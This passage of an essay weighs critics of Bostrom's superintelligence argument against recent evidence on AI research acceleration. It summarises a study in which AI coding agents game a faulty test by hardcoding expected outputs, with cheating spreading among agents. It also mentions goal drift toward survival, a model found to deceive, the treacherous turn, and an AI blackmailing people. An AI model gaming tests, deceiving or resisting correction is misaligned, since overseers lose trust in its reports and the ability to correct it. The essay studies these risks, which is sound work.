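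The first step of the scenario has since happened. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. DeepMind had trained it on well over 100,000 structures that biologists had measured over about half a century, so it did not deduce the shapes from first principles. This supports Geist on the importance of knowledge, since AlphaFold 2 would not have worked without that tedious laboratory work, but it counts against his pessimism, because once the measurements existed, a machine could use them to predict shapes that nobody had measured.

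The remaining steps are much harder. An AI would have to design proteins that do new jobs, not just predict the shape of a given protein, and a working nanofactory would need many new parts that function together. This would very plausibly take repeated experiments. But a patient AI could run them, or get people to run them, so Geist's objection is mostly to the speed and secrecy of the scenario.

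### AI research on AI

How fast AI could improve itself also depends on the need for experiments. If each new idea needs a test, and tests take time and computing power, then a cleverer researcher still has to wait for results. There are now measurements of this.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI systems choose experiments, which is roughly the job Lenat had to do for EURISKO. They wrote eight tasks typical of AI research, such as selecting training data and adapting existing models. The system under test proposes each experiment and interprets the result, while a separate AI coder, the same in every run, writes the program and runs it on a single high-end chip. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and used the best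 human attempt at each task as the standard.

The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. A model that needs 20 hours where the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3 months since.

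The rest of the results may give Geist some support. The quality of the final solutions, ignoring how much computing they took, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was missing from the published literature. The human experts didn't produce one either, so this does not show that people have an originality the machines lack. It may only reflect how hard it is to invent something in 40 hours on one chip.

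Two of the smaller experiments tested abilities that the old programs lacked. In the first, the models lost access to the scoring function and had to work from a vaguer description of success, which the General Problem Solver could not do. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the fall was not statistically significant. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the missing score and kept working. In the second experiment, models had to predict the results of 1,173 experiments without running them. The best model closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise. EURISKO could recognise a bad idea only by testing it exhaustively, whereas these models can often recognise one in advance, though much less reliably than by running the experiment.

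TasteVal's tasks are small, quick to score and chosen by someone else. The best evidence on the pace of research inside a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

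The estimate is uncertain. The benchmark behind it gives a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

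Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding Geist would most need to dispute, but it is among the hardest to check because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

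There is a good argument that experiments still limit the pace, and it comes from someone alarmed by the report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

progress in software ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

On this model, tripling the rate of progress through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall progress required software progress to be two to three times faster, which would take four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas get harder to find, the labour multiple may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Those reports are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, a huge increase in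 the work researchers can do has only doubled the rate at which the models improve, as we would expect if researchers spend much of their time waiting for tests.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with labour raised to the power 0.55 and computing power to 0.45. Tripling progress then takes 7.4 times the labour if computing power stays the same, but only three times if it triples too. When Tadepalli allows for the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

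So Geist was right that AI research would not escape trial and error. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's fast takeoff, which would last minutes or days, because a single attempt at one of TasteVal's small tasks can use 40 hours of computing. It matters little for a takeoff lasting months or years, which Bostrom also took seriously. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, and it assumes that the abilities they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast.

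### Goals that drift

Geist's last argument is against Bostrom's remedy, which was to give an AI good values before it became superintelligent. Bostrom expected the AI to protect those values afterwards because an agent has reason to keep its present goals. Geist thought the AI would fail to protect them. He argued that inventing new concepts is so useful that any human-level AI would do it, but that this amounts to translating a problem into a new language. Since logical reasoning is undecidable (no general procedure can settle every question), nobody can guarantee that each translation preserves the original meaning. An AI that kept inventing concepts would therefore risk changing what its goals meant. Geist expected the goals to mutate rapidly, probably towards something like the biological drives to survive and reproduce, and called this a "showstopper" for Bostrom's plan.

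This argument has the same flaw as the argument from intractability. Even if nothing guarantees that every translation is faithful, most of them may be, and a machine that cared about its goals could check important changes more thoroughly. EURISKO damaged itself, so the danger is real in at least one simple program. There is little evidence about modern systems, because people still direct the training of each new model and nobody has watched one rewrite itself through many generations.

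If Geist is right about drift, though, the control problem would be worse. A machine whose goals had mutated towards survival would pursue survival, as instrumental convergence predicts, along with other goals that nobody chose or knows. Geist also says that drift would affect systems of near-human or even lower intelligence, which he considered far more plausible than Bostrom's superintelligence, so the control problem would arise sooner. He could call the risk "grossly exaggerated" only because he believed that no machine would become powerful enough for its drifting goals to matter much, and he based that belief mainly on the argument about intractability.

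### Drexler's alternative

Geist and Bostrom both pictured a single machine that improves itself. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned that picture while working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which published his book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence* in January 2019. Drexler noted that people build AI systems for particular tasks, some of which are steps in AI research. He argued that as AI takes over more of these steps, progress speeds up, without any one system having to rewrite itself or have long-term goals. The result could be a large collection of AI services that together can do whatever a superintelligence could do.

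This is a much better engineering objection than Geist's, because it doesn't depend on machines staying weak. It also fits the acceleration at Anthropic better than Bostrom's image of a lone AI improving its own code. METR found that AI was speeding up the work of many researchers there, who still made the most important contributions.

After the release of GPT-4, Drexler (2023), in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, judged that the report's abstract model fitted reality "quite well", even though language models had diverged far from anything he had expected. He also stressed that he had meant to add to the concern about agents, not dismiss it. In a world full of powerful AI services, assembling a dangerous superintelligent agent would be fairly easy, and perhaps unavoidable. The models in TasteVal are already closer to agents than to narrow services, since each can pursue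 a goal for up to five days, choosing its own next steps.

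## Maciej Cegłowski's talk: the objection that nothing can be tested

Maciej Cegłowski, who ran the bookmarking site Pinboard, criticized Bostrom's book in a talk at a web conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). The talk is much funnier than Davis's or Geist's review, but less careful. In January 2017 MIRI published Matthew Gray's point-by-point reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*.

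### Six premises and two corrections

Cegłowski lists six premises that he thinks Bostrom's argument needs:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, which people could in principle copy in electronics.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and nothing caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, not of brains.
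6. Whatever its goals, an AI will want to improve itself.

Cegłowski says that anyone who accepts all six premises has to expect a runaway process that ends in disaster. His example is a robot that tells jokes. While its designers are away for the weekend, the robot repeatedly makes itself funnier and better at redesigning itself. When they return on Monday, its jokes are so funny that they die laughing.

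The sixth premise is stronger than Bostrom's claim. As Gray points out, Bostrom says only that self-improvement, where feasible, is a useful subgoal for many goals, so Cegłowski's brilliant roommate, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*, is not a counterexample. Gray adds that an unambitious AI might be good to build, but that companies have little commercial reason to build one.

Cegłowski also has the paperclip machine "become sentient" before it takes over, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require. The machine only has to be good at finding actions that serve its goal, and Gray thinks it could do that without being conscious. Some people who worry about AI also make this mistake. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience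 or similar states.

Cegłowski then attacks the argument from the inside view, which judges a claim on its merits, and from the outside view, which judges it by the people who make it and the record of similar claims. He imagines visitors in funny robes who give an irrefutable argument that a UFO is coming. On the inside view you should believe them, but on the outside view you are talking to a cult.

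Some of Cegłowski's inside-view arguments are jokes with a serious point. He says that Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, so a brilliant machine without a body might not get its way with people. Gray replies that people are much easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than cats, and that an AI with an internet connection could pay someone to catch the cat. Another argument helps Bostrom's case. Cegłowski says that people can't build a secure webcam, so they have little hope of getting an AI's values right at the first attempt. Gray agrees and concludes that people should look for designs that tolerate mistakes.

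### Data, brain surgery and motives

Cegłowski's best technical argument was that the AI of the time succeeded by "pouring absolutely massive amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks", not through clever algorithms that rewrite themselves. He saw no way to improve such a network "short of retraining on even more data". Gray replied "That may be true", but added in brackets that it might not be. He thought it didn't matter much, because people could have good reason to start work on the problem even if smarter-than-human machines were far away.

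The success of language models showed that Cegłowski was right about where progress would come from, but he was wrong that only more data could improve such networks. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined how far better methods had reduced the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard. An earlier estimate put the reduction between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model and found that most gave a reduction of less than a factor of 2. They could account for a total factor of 3,360, of which two changes supplied about 1,300. The larger was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, which researchers at Google published the year after the talk. The other was a better balance between the size of a network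 and the amount of training data.

These results also give Cegłowski some support. The better balance largely meant using more data for a network of a given size. The transformer's advantage over the older design also grew with scale, from a factor of about 8 in small training runs to an estimated 77 in runs as large as those of 2017. If that is typical, an AI that invented a better design would need a great deal of computing power to get the full benefit, and couldn't get it over a weekend on the hardware it already had.

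The argument from brain surgery concerns self-improvement more directly. Cegłowski argued that he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he is the best neurosurgeon in history, because brains are too interconnected. He suspected that the same would be true of AI. Gray answered that software differs from brains in this respect. An AI that found a faster way to do its arithmetic could install the change and restart, or copy itself into a new and better agent.

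Something close to Gray's example now exists. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an AI system at Meta that writes, tests and speeds up kernels, the low-level programs that tell a chip how to do a network's calculations. Meta uses these kernels to train and run the models that choose content and advertisements for billions of people. The kernels make those models cheaper to run, but they don't make the AI that wrote them any better at writing kernels. Cegłowski still has a point about the network itself, since nobody can pick out the numbers that make a model good at research and increase them. AI companies instead have their models help to build the next model, which is slower than editing the network directly would be but doesn't require anyone to understand how the network works.

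His third argument was against the orthogonality thesis. He said complex minds probably have complex motives, so a real paperclip maximizer would spend its time writing poems about paperclips. Gray saw no contradiction in a complex system having a simple goal, and gave the example of a corporation that maximizes its net present value. An agent that ranks plans by the number of paperclips they produce will choose building a factory over writing a poem. Gray added that complicated goals need not be humane.

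Gray and Cegłowski are arguing about different things. Gray defends well the thesis that an intelligent machine *could* have a simple goal. Cegłowski says that such a machine is unlikely, and so far he looks right, because today's language models have a jumble of tendencies from their training and nothing like a single goal. The paperclip maximizer is therefore a poor picture of current AI. But this is less reassuring than Cegłowski thought, because those tendencies can include a tendency to deceive, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

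### The comparison with religion

Cegłowski called the belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He described its God as all-knowing, all-powerful, and either benevolent or the Devil, and said its believers must act now and need money. He counted four ways the belief offers immortality, including resurrection from other people's memories. He also disliked multiplying tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers of future lives, which reminded him of communist promises that material comfort would come once the world had been fixed.

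The comparison is still popular. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, complains of people with "an evangelical conviction that the arrival of AI gods is imminent". In June 2026 the talk itself was the subject of Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*

Gray accepted that an idea's oddness is some evidence against it, but thought it should count for little once you have heard the arguments. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and you have to look at the results to tell them apart. Many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason would have lost the money.

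On the outside view, the movement's resemblance to religion justifies a low starting probability that it is right, but the final probability also depends on its arguments. Suppose that one in a hundred movements of this kind turns out to be right, and that the arguments for this one are 50 times as likely to look good if it is right as if it is wrong. The chance that it is right then rises from 1% to about 34%.

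Cegłowski's best reply would be to challenge the figure of 50. He says he is "an incredibly persuadable person", and cites an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed that one crackpot history after another convinced him even though they contradicted each other. If false arguments convince you as often as true ones, being convinced isn't evidence that an argument is true, so the 50 becomes 1 and the chance stays at 1%. This is a good reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive anyone is, but not a reason to think the conclusion is false.

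The starting probability also depends on what concern about AI risk is compared to. It resembles a doomsday cult in some ways, but in others it resembles scientists' warnings about a technology they are building. Gray listed ten researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who he thought gave the concern a respectable appearance. Someone who compared it to scientists' warnings would start well above 1%.

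Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has recommended the talk since 2019. In *The Reverent in the Right* (November 2026), he wrote that every critique it makes of "the online AI hivemind" is still true. He is mostly interested in what the talk says about the people who build AI. Bostrom listed six abilities an AI would need to take over the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Cegłowski joked that believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be working through this list themselves, and Recht says Anthropic is now trying to build a machine with all six.

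Recht also admits that none of the critics he recommends would have expected AI to become so good at programming. If he is right about what Anthropic is building, then a major company is trying to make the kind of machine the book warned about, which is an odd reason to dismiss Bostrom.

### String theory for programmers

The most serious charge in the talk is that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", interesting to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Gray conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem". MIRI responded by stating ideas precisely enough for others to find the mistakes, and by working on problems that would arise in many different systems. That helps to expose contradictions, but a consistent theory may still not describe any machine that people will build.

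Cegłowski's opening story shows that a danger can be worth taking seriously before anyone can test it. In 1945 physicists asked whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire by starting a self-sustaining fusion reaction between nitrogen nuclei. They couldn't safely test this, so they calculated the answer, which they could trust because they understood nuclear reactions well. Cegłowski thinks our understanding of minds is more like alchemy. When a user called thoughtpeddler posted the talk to the forum Hacker News in June 2026, one reader objected that this poor understanding makes things worse, since the physicists had numbers to rule out a disaster and nobody has them for AI. The objection is fair, although the lack of numbers isn't evidence that a disaster is likely.

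Gray also tried to make the disagreement easier to settle. He gave five beliefs and said that he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped holding any one of them:

1. A machine can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.
2. Other things being equal, more computational ability brings more power.
3. More computational ability also helps a system to improve itself, and this feedback could be fast enough to double its ability in weeks or months instead of years.
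4. Companies stand to make a lot of money from agents that work on their own and more or less maximize whatever objective they are given.
5. Empathy, moral reasoning and restraint depend partly on special features of the human brain, so it is easier to build a general problem solver without empathy than with it.

Some of these beliefs now have evidence for or against them. The three-month doubling time that Jaffe and Sherburn measured falls between weeks and years, and it covers only one research skill. Companies want autonomous agents, but the ones they sell probably don't maximize anything. The evidence is strongest against the fifth belief, because language models picked up moral reasoning along with their other abilities. However, developers have to train restraint separately.

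Researchers can also test for reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, fixing the design and predictions of each beforehand. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code to give the wrong answer that the test expected.

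In most of the experiments the agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which usually marked code that passed the tests as accepted. Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, with these results:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains a cheat marked accepted | 94% |
| Record adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
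| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| New problem and empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem and empty record, after an earlier empty record | 32% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy: 33% did so in the first round, in teams whose record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams when they did not.

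Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

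This tests one part of Bostrom's theory, and the result could have gone against it, as it did for one model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Making a model capable therefore does not inevitably lead to reward hacking. The experiments also show that a model's good behaviour when alone is a poor guide to its behaviour in a group, which matters to anyone who relies on safety tests.

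These experiments show very little about superintelligence. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents had no long-term plans and nothing to gain from power over people. Vaid favors the explanation that they took the word "accepted" as permission, which many of them gave as their reason. They behaved more like employees copying colleagues' bad habits than like a machine that concludes humans are in its way.

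Bareis and colleagues say that nobody can prove or disprove scenarios in which AI escapes control, and that we can only judge how plausible they are. This is true of the whole story, but researchers can test some of its steps. Cegłowski limited his claim to the technology of 2016, and since then researchers have been able to experiment on machines that follow instructions, work in teams and break rules. The treacherous turn is much harder to test, because a model waiting to turn against people could behave as well as a safe one.

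### Does the distant risk distract from present ones?

Cegłowski ended with the harms he thought people should worry about instead, such as surveillance, exploitation and careless automation. He compared the AI world to atomic scientists so worried about setting fire to the atmosphere that they forget they are also making nuclear weapons. Gray, who like Cegłowski gave no evidence, thought that attention to one danger would probably draw attention to related ones, and that work on the harder, long-term problems needed to start early.

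Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants still thought these harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

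The only hint of distraction came in the second of the three experiments, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment found no such effect.

An online survey using five headlines doesn't show how governments and foundations divide their money, and Cegłowski was talking about the people who run the industry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about funding and regulation, and treats the question as open. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) asserts that talk of extinction diverts policy and funding from present harms. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the premises of this distraction argument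 and finds them largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside the talk of extinction. This doesn't quite settle the question, since that attention might have grown faster otherwise, but people who claim a diversion should be able to identify the funding or laws that were lost to it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and how they connect. Reward hacking is one such connection. An agent that fakes passing a test is a nuisance to users of its software today, and the same habit would be far more dangerous in a machine nobody could correct.
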